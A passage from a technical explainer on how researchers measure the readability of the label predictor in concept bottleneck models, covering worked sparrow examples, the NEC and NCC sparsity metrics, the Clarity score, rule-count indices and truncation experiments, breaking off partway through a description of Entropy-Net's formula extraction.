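# Measuring how readable the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model is

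## What a concept head is and what it means to read one

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its prediction in two stages. The first stage takes a raw input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores a list of concepts that people have named, such as "striped chest" or "white throat". The second stage predicts a label, here the species, from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and wrote it as

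ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns the input x into k concept scores and f turns the k scores into the predicted label ŷ. The function f is the label predictor, or head. The label depends on the input only through the scores, so a person who can read f can account for any label once the scores are known. How the scores came about remains hidden inside g, which is usually a large neural network.

Whether people can read f is a separate question. Papers that propose a new head usually support their claim of readability with a number, such as a count of nonzero weights, rules or tree levels, or the rate at which extracted rules agree with the head. Far fewer papers test the head with people.

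### A head small enough to read in full

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model that tells two sparrow species apart, Le Conte's and Savannah, from six visual attributes. They stopped at six to spare their participants effort. Three of those attributes, with invented weights, are enough to show what a head looks like:

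score = 2 × (warm-colored eyebrow) + 1 × (warm-colored chest) − 2 × (striped chest) − 0.5

Each attribute counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A positive score means Le Conte's, and any other score means Savannah.

The same function can be written as three rules. The bird is a Le Conte's sparrow if it has a warm eyebrow and no stripes, or a warm chest and no stripes, or a warm eyebrow and a warm chest. The function can also be written as a decision tree that tests for stripes, then the eyebrow, then the chest if the answer is still open. The sum has three weights and a constant, the rules have six conditions, and the tree has five tests, only two or three of which are used for any one bird. The counts differ even though all three versions give the same answer for every combination of present and absent attributes.

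That agreement depends on the scores being zeros and ones, which they are not in most models. Suppose the first stage outputs 0.9 for the eyebrow, 0.2 for the chest and 0.6 for the stripes. The weighted sum is then 0.3, so the model predicts Le Conte's. Rounding the scores first gives a bird with a warm eyebrow, a plain-colored chest and stripes. No rule covers that bird, so it gets the default label, Savannah. A reader who knows the weights but thinks of each concept as "present" or "absent" will therefore wrongly predict the model's label for this bird. Continuous scores can also carry information about the label that the concept names don't describe, a problem known as leakage.

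In two of the training schemes that Koh and colleagues tested for classification, the head receives unbounded scores (logits) instead of probabilities. With logits, a weight of 2 does not limit how much a concept can contribute.

### The forms a head takes

Real heads are much larger than the sparrow example, and they come in at least six forms.

- A dense linear head has a weight for every pair of concept and label. For bird identification Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer from 112 attributes to 200 species, which makes 22,400 weights.
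- In a sparse linear head, a training penalty has driven most of these weights to zero. Label-free CBM, a model that gets its concept list from a language model, has a head of this kind. As *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes it, the head works on standardized scores, so a weight multiplies how far a concept lies above or below its average.
- A rule set joins conditions with AND into rules, and rules with OR into a formula for each label. Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form.
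- A decision tree runs a sequence of tests on concepts and ends in a label. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, fitted one with a depth of eight tests to bird data. It matched the accuracy of a model whose head was a network with 60,000 parameters, but the tree itself settled only 57% of the inputs and passed the rest to a black box.
- A small neural network can serve as the head, with logic formulas extracted from it afterwards. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, cite two examples: the ψ network, which relies on a sparsity penalty and pruning, and Entropy-Net, which adds a loss term that favors concise formulas. The network still makes the predictions, and the formulas are a description of it that may or may not be accurate.
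- Some models generate a separate expression for each input. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, name two, DCR (which produces logical rules) and LICEM (which produces linear equations).

The list is not exhaustive. De Santis and colleagues also used a search procedure to choose the formula. For a dataset of pendulum images, it found 8 × sin(θ) + 10, which is easy to read for anyone who knows what a sine is.

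Linear heads are by far the most common, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, May 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers. When a linear head is not accurate enough, researchers usually use a small neural network instead. Schwartz and colleagues object that two-layer networks are common in this role even though f is supposed to be the interpretable part. Koh and colleagues had already used a three-layer network in their original work on concept bottleneck models, to grade knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts.

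### What a reader does with a head

"Readable" is vague unless we specify what the reader has to do. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, defined three tasks and tested them on written rule sets about the food and medicine preferences of imaginary aliens. They chose aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The rules did not come from concept bottleneck models, but the tasks apply directly to them.

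In simulation, the reader gets the written-out head and a set of concept values and has to predict the head's output. For a sparrow with a warm eyebrow, no warm chest and stripes, the sum is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the answer is Savannah. This answer is correct because it matches the head's output, even if the bird is not really a Savannah sparrow.

In verification, the reader also gets a stated output and has to check whether it follows. This can be much less work than simulation, depending on the form of the head. To confirm "Le Conte's" from the three rules, the reader only has to find one that applies, but to confirm "Savannah", they have to check that all three fail. With the weighted sum, the arithmetic is much the same in both cases. A reader may also want to verify a general property, such as that the head never outputs "Le Conte's" for a bird with no warm coloring. This is easy to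 see from the rules, since each requires a warm eyebrow or a warm chest.

The remaining task is to say what would change the output, which the literature defines in two ways. Lage and colleagues told participants about one changed observation and asked whether the recommendation would go from right to wrong or the reverse. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a harder version, in which the reader has to find a change that produces a desired output. For example, a sparrow with a warm eyebrow, no warm chest and no stripes scores 1.5. Adding stripes or removing the warm eyebrow changes the answer to Savannah, but changing the chest does not. The search is harder in a head with 200 species, because lowering one species' score changes the answer only if another species overtakes it.

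Users of a concept bottleneck model can also answer such questions without reading the head, by editing a concept score, running the head again and looking at the new label. Koh and colleagues present this kind of intervention as a main advantage of the design, and people seem to use it to explore. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts' interventions split almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features. According to the same study, users have to probe the model repeatedly to learn how sensitive it is to each concept, which may not be practical or obvious for everyone. Probing works just as well on a head that nobody could read, so successful probing is weak evidence that a head is readable.

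### Reading the whole head and reading one decision

Each of these tasks can concern one input or all of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the relevant scope depends on the purpose. Someone looking for bias needs to know the model's overall patterns, while an applicant whose loan was refused needs the reasons for that refusal.

The two scopes differ most clearly in trees. A tree of depth eight can contain up to 255 tests, but no single input goes through more than eight. Ragkousis and Parbhoo make viewing their complete merged tree optional, for when its size is reasonable, and consider individual decision paths more informative for explaining particular groups of inputs. Focusing on a single input helps less with linear heads. Scoring one bird species with the dense head of Koh and colleagues takes up to 112 products, and simulating the output means repeating this for all 200 species,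 since the label is whichever species scores highest. A chart of the top few weights for the winning species does not contain enough information to simulate the decision. *ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, compared a tree and a sparse linear model on the same concepts and found that the linear model spread its evidence over many of them, especially on the more complex tasks, while the tree gave a more local path.

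The extreme case is a head that generates a new expression for each input. Each expression may be short and easy to simulate or verify, but a reader can't read the head as a whole because the next input produces another expression. De Santis and colleagues therefore describe the complexity of DCR and LICEM as infinite. They plotted the weight that LICEM gave to brown underparts as evidence for one species, the Crested Auklet, and found a continuous spread of values around zero. Their own linear model, restricted to two sets of weights, used two fixed values that a person can look up. They acknowledge that the network that chooses between the two sets is a black box, so a reader can inspect both equations and still not know which one will apply to the next bird.

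### Proxies and human outcomes

A human outcome is something a researcher measures in people who use the head. Lage and colleagues recorded response time, accuracy and a rating of how easy the explanation was to use. A proxy is a quantity that a program computes from the head alone to stand in for such an outcome. Doshi-Velez and Kim call evaluation by proxy "functionally-grounded". They distinguish it from "human-grounded" evaluation, where people do simplified tasks, and "application-grounded" evaluation, where people (ideally domain experts) do the real task.

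Researchers use proxies mostly for practical reasons. Experiments with people take time and money and often need approval from an ethics board. A count takes almost no time or money, and anyone who repeats it on the same head gets the same number. Training also needs a quantity of this sort, because people cannot evaluate the head at every step. The standard example is a penalty on the size of the weights. Ragkousis and Parbhoo cite another, tree regularization, which uses decision trees to approximate the boundaries of a neural network.

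Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of model, or the penalty, works as intended. This condition matters because a proxy can be right about extreme cases without helping designers with the choices they face. Lage and colleagues note that nobody would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five, but that a designer still can't tell from this whether to aim for fewer nodes or shorter average paths.

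Proxies also depend on assumptions about the reader. De Santis and colleagues measure complexity mainly by counting the nodes in an expression. They assume the user understands each symbol, and acknowledge that a compact expression doesn't help if its symbols are unintelligible. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found no clear consensus on what "understandability" means for concept-based explanations. They used three proxies: how complex the function is, how many concepts it uses, and whether the concepts appear as yes/no values, probabilities or unbounded numbers. Counting weights covers only part of this. The sparrow head has three weights whether its inputs are zeros and ones or arbitrary decimals, but the decimals are clearly harder to work with mentally.

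Some researchers check a proxy against people. *Clarity* (2026) proposes a computed score for concept bottleneck models and compares it with the results of a human study. Each trial in the study showed up to 70 concepts, colored by whether they supported or opposed the prediction.

Human outcomes also need care, because not all of them concern the head. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) separates intrinsic tasks, such as verification, from extrinsic goals, such as noticing when a system is about to make a mistake. People ultimately care about the extrinsic goals, but these are harder to test cleanly. Bogani and colleagues measured extrinsic outcomes in 705 participants: how accurately they classified emails and birds with the model's help, how confident they were and how much they trusted the model. The display showed the predicted label and six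 boxes, blue for a detected concept and gray for an undetected one, so a participant could do well without knowing the head's weights.

In their survey of the field, Knab and colleagues also find no commonly accepted definition of interpretability, although it is the main motivation for concept bottleneck models. Some papers equate it with consistent concepts, others with how well interventions work or how sparse the explanations are, often only implicitly. User studies are scarce, and many test only the vocabulary, by asking whether the concept names mean something to people. They don't test whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or find faults. When papers offer successful debugging as evidence, they often simulate it without a human user. Knab and colleagues also note that many papers report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts, which favors large concept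 sets, and that systematic comparisons between sparse concept scores and sparse weights are limited.

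## Counting nonzero weights and contributing concepts

When a linear head gives a concept a weight of zero for a class, the reader can ignore that concept when computing the class's score. Papers on linear heads therefore usually report readability as the number of nonzero weights. This number depends largely on a setting that the researchers choose during training.

### How training sets weights to zero

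The usual method is the elastic net. With the first stage of the model fixed, a program searches for the weights w and constants that minimize

prediction error + λ × [α × Σ|w| + (1 − α) × ½ × Σw²].

The sums run over every weight in the head. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which grows as the head gives less probability to the correct label. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of its two parts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) used α = 0.99, which puts nearly all of the penalty on the absolute values.

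The absolute-value part of the penalty grows at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero. If a concept can't reduce the prediction error at that rate, its best weight is exactly zero. The squared part barely grows near zero, so it shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Both parts penalize all concepts' weights equally, which is appropriate only if the concept scores are on a common scale. Researchers therefore usually standardize each score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data.

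Each value of λ gives one head. Lowering λ step by step gives a sequence of heads, called the regularization path, which runs from a head whose weights are all zero to a dense one. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) presents a solver that computes the whole path in hours on one graphics processor, even for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Several later concept bottleneck models use this solver.

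The researcher then has to choose a head from the path. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest head whose validation performance was within 5% of the best. They also found that an ImageNet classifier could remain accurate with about 20 of 2,048 features per class. Their features were unnamed internal features of a network rather than concepts, but the head has the same form. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights, because they found that decisions were still interpretable and accuracy was still good. Their ImageNet head has 34,550 nonzero weights out of about 4.5 million.

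### The Number of Effective Concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, made this count into a metric that others could use to compare models. They call it the Number of Effective Concepts, or NEC:

NEC = (1/C) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}.

Here C is the number of classes, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and the term in braces counts as 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. NEC is therefore the average number of nonzero weights per class. The ImageNet head of Oikarinen and colleagues has an NEC of about 34.6. A dense head's NEC equals its number of concepts, which is 112 for the bird model of Koh and colleagues.

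To reach a target NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train heads at 50 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with the smallest value 1/500 of the largest. They take the head whose NEC is nearest the target and set its smallest weights to zero until its NEC equals the target.

The paper's main target is 5, chosen so that users could easily inspect all the concepts behind a decision. This is a reasonable guess about users, but the paper does not compare their performance at 5 with 10 or 20. It also reports average accuracy over six levels from 5 to 30, so its results don't depend only on the target of 5.

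They also wanted a low count to limit leakage. They prove that a linear head with enough concepts can match any linear classifier built directly on the network's internal features, even if the concepts are random. A small NEC limits this. This argument is about what information the concept scores carry, so it applies whether or not anyone reads the head.

NEC is an average, so individual classes can differ from it. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the number of nonzero weights per class for two heads with an NEC of 5, one for birds and one for scenes. Most classes had around five, and a few had more.

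### The Number of Contributing Concepts

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) objects that NEC limits how many concepts a model with few classes can use. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole head. A two-way classifier with a single score, like the one in the sparrow example, could use only five. But images of the same class can look very different. In the paper's example, a pineapple may be peeled or growing in a field. A head may need many concepts to recognize all of these images, even if each image involves only a few.

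Their alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), counts products instead of weights. For image i and class r, the contribution of concept k is the absolute value of its score times its weight:

u = |score of concept k on image i × weight of concept k for class r|.

The contributions are then put in order, largest first, and NCC is the number needed to reach a fixed share τ of their total, averaged over all N images and all C classes:

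NCC = (1/NC) × Σᵢ Σᵣ min{κ : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ × (u₍₁₎ + … + u₍K₎)}.

K is the number of concepts in the model, and u₍₁₎ is the largest contribution. De Santis, Tong and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and adjust λ until the average reaches the level they want.

Suppose ten concepts have nonzero weights for a class, and on one image their absolute contributions are 4, 2.5, 2, 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. These add up to 10, so 95% coverage requires 9.5. The first three contributions add up to 8.5, and the fourth brings the sum to exactly 9.5. This class adds 10 to the count of nonzero weights, but this image and class enter the NCC average as 4. That number depends on the coverage threshold τ, and would be 3 at 80% and 6 at 99%.

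At 100% coverage the count is 10 again. De Santis, Tong and colleagues prove that NCC at full coverage equals NEC if no concept score is exactly zero, which is a safe assumption for their standardized scores.

As a share of all concepts, the difference between the two measures is largest for the dataset with the fewest classes, as their objection would lead one to expect. They trained their own model to an NCC of 5 and to an NEC of 5, then counted the concepts that still had at least one nonzero weight. For birds (200 classes), the head used 271 of 278 concepts under NCC and 253 under NEC. For ImageNet, it used 2,572 and 2,343 of 2,648. For skin-lesion images (seven classes), it used 47 and 29 of 73. With seven classes, an NEC of 5 allows only 35 nonzero weights in total, so the head trained to that level could not have used 47 concepts.

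Because of this relaxation, a head with an NCC of 5 can have any number of nonzero weights, as long as most of them contribute little on most images. NCC is therefore a proxy for how readable single decisions are, but a poor measure of whether someone can read the whole head.

### Coverage does not guarantee the decision

Even for a single decision, 95% coverage may not be enough to tell which class has the highest score. In the example above, the four largest contributions add up to 9.5 and the other six to 0.5. Suppose all ten are positive and the class, A, has no constant, so its score is 10. Another class, B, has contributions of 5, 3, 1.7 and 0.1, for a score of 9.8. Class A scores 0.2 higher, but its four largest contributions alone add up to less than B's score.

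A reader shown only enough concepts to reach 95% coverage sees four for A and three for B. The visible contributions add up to 9.5 for A and 9.7 for B, so the reader picks B. The omitted concepts add 0.5 to A but only 0.1 to B, and that difference of 0.4 is larger than the margin of 0.2.

The reader can be sure that A wins only if its visible lead over each other class is greater than the omitted contributions of A and that class combined. A fixed percentage can't ensure this, because the margin between two classes has no fixed relation to the size of their contributions.

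The problem is worse when contributions have mixed signs, because NCC adds up their absolute values while the head adds up the signed values. Suppose a class's positive contributions sum to +30 and its negative ones to −28. Its score is 2, but the absolute values sum to 58, and the 5% that the count may leave out is 2.9. The omitted concepts could therefore change the sign of the score.

The main definition of NCC by De Santis, Tong and colleagues averages over all classes, which adds another difficulty. In a model of 200 bird species, 199 of every 200 terms in the average concern classes the model did not predict. They mention that NCC can also be computed for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a reader of an explanation sees.

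### Counting a share of the logit, or counting active concepts

A similar metric counts the concepts needed to reach 90% of the class score (the logit). It and NCC both give 4 in the ten-concept example, but they can differ when contributions have mixed signs, even at the same threshold. If the contributions are +6, +3 and −2, the logit is 7 and the 90% mark is 6.3, so two concepts are enough. The absolute contributions sum to 11, and 90% of that is 9.9, so NCC needs all three. A count based on the logit can therefore leave out a large negative contribution.

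Either count can also fall below the number of nonzero weights because many concepts are inactive. This happens in DN-CBM, which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Discover-then-Name*. DN-CBM first finds concepts inside CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and then names them. The first stage outputs exactly zero for most concepts on any given image. The head multiplies these scores directly by its weights, so a nonzero weight often contributes nothing. The proof that NCC at full coverage equals NEC assumes that scores are never exactly zero, so it fails for such a head. The head also has its own sparsity penalty, the absolute-value part of the elastic net without the squared part.

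*Clarity* takes the idea of counting active concepts further and ignores the weights altogether. In its models, each concept has a gate for each image, and the concept is active if the gate value reaches a threshold. The Clarity score combines three quantities:

- sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive on an image, averaged over images
- precision, the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present
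- accuracy, the share of images that get the correct label.

The score is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy), so one low value lowers it sharply. The threshold is the value from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, that gives the highest score on validation data.

Neither NEC nor NCC measures precision. Two of the reported results on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with 312 annotated attributes, show how much this matters. The best model had a sparsity of 0.966, or about 11 active attributes per image, and Label-free CBM had 0.962, or about 12. A count of active concepts would therefore rate them almost equally, but their precision was 0.54 and 0.17, and their Clarity scores were 0.72 and 0.35. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Label-free CBM, which was tested with the CUB attributes in place of its own concepts. The paper acknowledges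 that the method was designed for a different setting.

The Clarity score is, however, a weak measure of how much there is to read. If the best model activated 30 attributes instead of 10, with the same precision and accuracy, there would be three times as much to read, but sparsity would fall from 0.968 to 0.904 and the Clarity score only from 0.717 to 0.705. In the paper's own experiments, leaving sparsity out of the formula did not change how the models ranked. The score also doesn't depend on the number of nonzero weights. With 11 active attributes and a dense head for 200 species, the reader still has 2,200 products to consider for one bird. Because precision requires annotations for each image, the paper could only use datasets that have them.

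### A count per class hides the total

NEC and NCC are both averages per class, so a small value can understate the size of the whole label predictor. An NEC of 5 means 1,000 nonzero weights for a dataset with 200 classes, and 5,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

A reader can't skip most of these products by looking only at the class of interest, because a concept with zero weight for species A can still make A lose by raising the score of species B. The reader needs all 1,000 products to check that A wins, though only about ten to check that it beats one named rival.

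The one exception is a concept with the same nonzero weight for every class. It adds 1 to NEC but has no effect on the label, because it changes every class's score by the same amount. Two heads can therefore make identical decisions and have different NECs. Such concepts should be rare in trained heads, because the elastic net penalizes their unneeded weights.

Models with the same NEC can have very different vocabularies. At an NEC of 5, the model of De Santis, Tong and colleagues spreads its 1,000 weights over 253 concepts, or about four weights per concept. A reader simulating that head needs up to 253 concept scores for each bird. LM4CV has a dense head, so it can reach an NEC of 5 only by having five concepts in total. It also has 1,000 weights, but the reader needs only five scores. However, every bird is then explained with the same five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues show three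 such explanations for LM4CV, and each includes a broad tail "shorter than other pelican species", although the model's other reasons describe nothing like a pelican for any of the three birds. Few people would call this more readable than a larger vocabulary of relevant concepts, but NEC does not distinguish between the two.

The per-class average is most useful for comparing heads with the same number of classes and similar vocabularies. To describe the whole head, a paper should also report the total number of nonzero weights and the number of concepts in use, which are both easy to compute from the same matrix.

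### Showing a dense head by its largest weights

A designer could train a dense head instead of a sparse one and show only its largest weights. The explanation would be just as short. Two experiments tested how well the weights shown represent the whole head.

Srivastava and colleagues took four models for the CUB birds, set all but the five largest weights for each class to zero, and counted how many predictions changed. This changed 0.12% of predictions for their own model, VLG-CBM, which they had already trained to an NEC of 5. It changed 49.21% for Label-free CBM, 81.40% for LaBo (another model with a dense head and concepts from a language model), and 98.34% for LM4CV.

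The figure for VLG-CBM is almost guaranteed to be low, since its classes have about five weights to begin with. It isn't zero, presumably because the few classes with more than five lose the extra ones. The other three figures are more informative. The figure for Label-free CBM is perhaps the most surprising, because its head is already sparse by most standards, yet cutting it from 25 to 35 weights per class down to five changed almost half of the decisions.

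The test does not exactly match what users see. Srivastava and colleagues removed the same weights for all images, whereas explanations usually list the largest contributions for one image, which vary between images. A list chosen for each image might do better, but it would probably still be far from complete for a dense head. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the top five concepts explain only a few percent of a dense model's decision, but often 60–70% of a sparse model's. In one explanation from LaBo, the five largest contributions were 0.02 each, and the remaining concepts together contributed 41.25. In one from LM4CV, the list began with contributions of +141 and +100, while the concepts not listed added up to −257.

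Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on image and text classifiers, but measured accuracy instead of changed decisions. They first kept only the k features with the largest weights, then kept only the others, with k set to 10 for the image tasks and 5 for the text tasks. "Robust" networks are trained to withstand small malicious changes to the image. Places-10 has ten types of scene, SST contains film-review sentences labeled by sentiment, and the last three rows are for detecting offensive comments. All figures are accuracies in percent, rounded to one decimal place.

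| Task | All features: dense | All features: sparse | Top k: dense | Top k: sparse | Rest: dense | Rest: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard) | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 | 55.2 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet (robust) | 61.2 | 60.0 | 29.0 | 45.8 | 34.7 | 19.8 |
| Places-10 (standard) | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 10.0 |
| Places-10 (robust) | 80.2 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 40.2 |
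| SST | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 | 57.9 | 50.0 |
| Obscene comments | 80.4 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 72.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Insult comments | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The SST row is the clearest. The dense head was close to guessing (50%) with only its five most heavily weighted features, and lost only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy without them. An explanation that showed those five features would have shown almost nothing that its accuracy depended on. The sparse head reached its full accuracy with its top five features, and the rest were close to useless.

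Wong and colleagues conclude that the top features of dense heads consistently fail to capture the model's performance, but their own table shows an exception. For the standard Places-10 network, the top ten features did slightly better than the full dense head. The other features did nearly as well on their own, so apparently many features carried the same information and the top ten were just one of several sufficient sets. Two heads can also each be right 83% of the time and still disagree on many images, so the share of changed decisions is a better test than accuracy of whether a short explanation describes the head.

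Truncation also hurt some sparse heads. The robust ImageNet head fell from 60.0% to 45.8%. If a display shows ten weights, a head trained to have ten weights is safer than one that has 20 or 30. Wong and colleagues also tested dense and sparse heads with people, who correctly predicted the outputs of the sparse heads far more often.

### What a count leaves out

Every nonzero weight, positive or negative, adds the same amount to NEC. In models with standardized scores, concept scores can also be negative. A negative weight times a negative score gives a positive contribution, so a low concept score can count as evidence for a class. Explanations mark such concepts with "NOT". In the top-five lists for the CUB birds, Srivastava and colleagues found that these concepts made up 23.10% of the entries for Label-free CBM and 0.56% for VLG-CBM.

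These entries can be hard to use. De Santis, Tong and colleagues print an explanation from a modified version of VLG-CBM for the Great Grey Shrike, a bird. Its four strongest reasons are "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body", "NOT large black spider" and "NOT small blue green body". All four are true of the shrike, but they are also true of many other things. NEC counts these four weights the same as four weights on features that the bird has.

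The label "NOT" also has two meanings in the figures of Oikarinen and colleagues. It marks a negative weight in charts of the head and a negative score in charts of a single decision. A negative score only means that the concept scored below its average on the training images. Suppose the average logit for "black wings" is 3 and a particular bird gets 2. A logit of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the wings are black, but the explanation would show "NOT black wings".

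Counts also don't reflect how precisely a reader has to know the weights. A weight of 2 and a weight of 1.8374 each count as one. If a reader rounds ten contributions to one decimal place, each can be off by up to 0.05 and the total by up to 0.5, which is again more than the margin of 0.2 in the example above. Published charts often leave out small weights. Oikarinen and colleagues drew only weights above 0.05 in absolute value, in a head whose largest weights were usually between 0.5 and 1. De Santis, Tong and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1. These cutoffs make the charts easier to read, but the count still includes the weights that the charts omit, because the head uses them to make predictions.

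Correlated concepts make the count partly arbitrary. Suppose two concepts always have the same score. A head with a weight of 2 on the first and 0 on the second makes the same predictions as a head with 1 on each, or one with 5 on the first and −3 on the second. The first head has one nonzero weight and the others have two. A reader of the third would conclude that the second concept counts against the class, even though its score never differs from the first concept's. The elastic net penalty rules out the third head, because its absolute weights sum to 8 instead of 2. The absolute-value part of the penalty is the same for the first two heads, but the squared part is smaller for the even split (a sum of squares of 2 instead of 4). With α at 0.99, the squared part has little effect, so when concepts are similar but not identical, small differences in the data can decide which one gets the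 weight.

Oikarinen and colleagues had a language model write a second list of concepts for ImageNet, then retrained their model with it. Accuracy was almost the same (71.89%, against an average of 71.95% with the first list), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. A low count can therefore make an explanation look more definite than it is, when another short list of concepts would have worked equally well.

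Near-duplicate concepts can also fill up a short list. Srivastava and colleagues show an explanation from LaBo, limited to an NEC of 5, in which three of the five concepts are about goldfinches. Two of these are about the bird often forming flocks with other goldfinches, and one includes the words "and similar small birds". Several methods filter out concepts with similar names before training, which removes many duplicates but not pairs such as "webbed feet" and "water", whose names differ but whose scores may well be correlated.

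Finally, a count doesn't capture the kind of number each weight multiplies, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as a separate proxy. The sparse heads of Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and the model of De Santis, Tong and colleagues all take standardized, unbounded concept scores, even when NEC is low. With five yes/no concepts, a class has at most 2⁵ = 32 possible scores, which a designer could list in a lookup table, but with five unbounded concept scores no such table is possible and the reader has to do the multiplication.

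## Counting rules, conditions and tree levels

A reader of a rule set or a decision tree only has to check whether conditions hold, without multiplying anything, so papers on these heads measure size in rules, conditions or tree levels. The same function can usually be written as more than one rule set or more than one tree, and the count depends on which one a program produces.

### Rules and conditions

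The simplest count is the number of rules. The length of a rule is the number of conditions in it, and adding up the lengths gives the total number of conditions. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, use this total, which they take from an earlier paper, as an "interpretability index":

Int = Σ length(r), summed over every rule r in the set.

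The sparrow head from the beginning has three rules with two conditions each, so its index is 6. The default label, Savannah, adds nothing.

Margot and Luta admit that the formula may seem naive, but consider it reasonable because the index grows with both the number of rules and their length. However, one rule with six conditions has the same index, 6, as six rules with one condition each. A reader has to check all six conditions to confirm that the long rule applies, but can rule it out as soon as one condition fails. With the six short rules, one condition that holds is enough to confirm that a rule applies, but the reader has to check all six to confirm that none does.

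To compare algorithms, Margot and Luta divide the lowest index in the comparison by each algorithm's index. Two models with indices of 6 and 12 get simplicity scores of 1 and 0.5. Adding a third model with an index of 3 lowers the first two scores to 0.5 and 0.25, although neither model has become harder to read. Margot and Luta note that scoring an algorithm by itself would require a threshold, which could come from a survey on the largest rule set people are willing to use.

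Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, also count total conditions, for rules that they extract from large collections of trees. Their score for an explanation combines its agreement with the original model and a term for size,

1 / (1 + e^(5 × (L/(m × n) − 1))),

where L is the total number of conditions, m the number of classes and n the number of features. The term is close to 1 for very small rule sets and falls to one half when L equals m × n. For a bird model with 112 attributes and 200 species, that midpoint is 22,400 conditions, the same as the number of weights in the dense linear head of Koh and colleagues. The formula therefore defines "too large" relative to the dataset, not to what a person can read.

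### Ordered lists and overlapping rules

None of these totals shows how the rules combine. In an unordered set, each rule applies whenever its conditions hold. In an ordered list, the first rule that holds decides the label, and the reader has to ignore the rest. An ordered list for the sparrows could look like this:

1. If the bird has a warm eyebrow and a warm chest, it is a Le Conte's sparrow.
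2. Otherwise, if it has stripes, it is a Savannah sparrow.
3. Otherwise, if it has a warm eyebrow, it is a Le Conte's sparrow.
4. Otherwise, if it has a warm chest, it is a Le Conte's sparrow.
5. Otherwise, it is a Savannah sparrow.

The list gives the same answers as the three unordered rules but has five conditions instead of six. Its fourth rule has only one printed condition but applies only to birds with a warm chest, no stripes and no warm eyebrow, so someone who reads that rule alone will misunderstand it. The printed count is a fair measure for a reader who works through the list from the top, but it is too low for one who wants to know what a particular rule means.

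Unordered sets have a different problem, overlap, measured as the share of inputs that satisfy more than one rule. Overlap matters only when the rules disagree. Of the eight possible combinations of sparrow attributes, one (warm eyebrow, warm chest, no stripes) satisfies all three rules, but all three give the same label. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) gives an example of rules that disagree. One gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening departures from large hubs a 35% chance. A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on a snowy December day satisfies both.

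Many programs settle such conflicts by ranking the rules, for example by accuracy, and using the highest-ranked rule that applies. Yang and van Leeuwen point out that this adds the invisible condition "unless a higher-ranked rule applies" to the other rules. They consider this even harder to trace than the order of a list, because neither the ranking nor the overlaps appear in the printed rules. Their own method doesn't rank the rules. For a flight that satisfies both rules, it estimates the chance of delay from all flights that satisfy at least one of them, and its training favors rules that give similar probabilities where they overlap. Each of the two rules has two printed conditions, so the total is the same however a program handles the conflict.

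### Turning a network into rules

One of the neural heads with extracted formulas is Entropy-Net, the entropy-based network of Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*. For each class, it first works out which concepts matter. The program adds up the absolute weights that leave concept j to get a total γⱼ, and converts the totals into shares that sum to 1:

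αⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) / Σ e^(γ/τ).

τ is a setting called the temperature. Training penalizes the entropy of these shares, which is lowest when a single concept has all the weight, so the network learns to rely on few concepts. The program then extracts a formula in several steps:

1. It divides each share by the largest one and drops every concept whose result is below 0.5.
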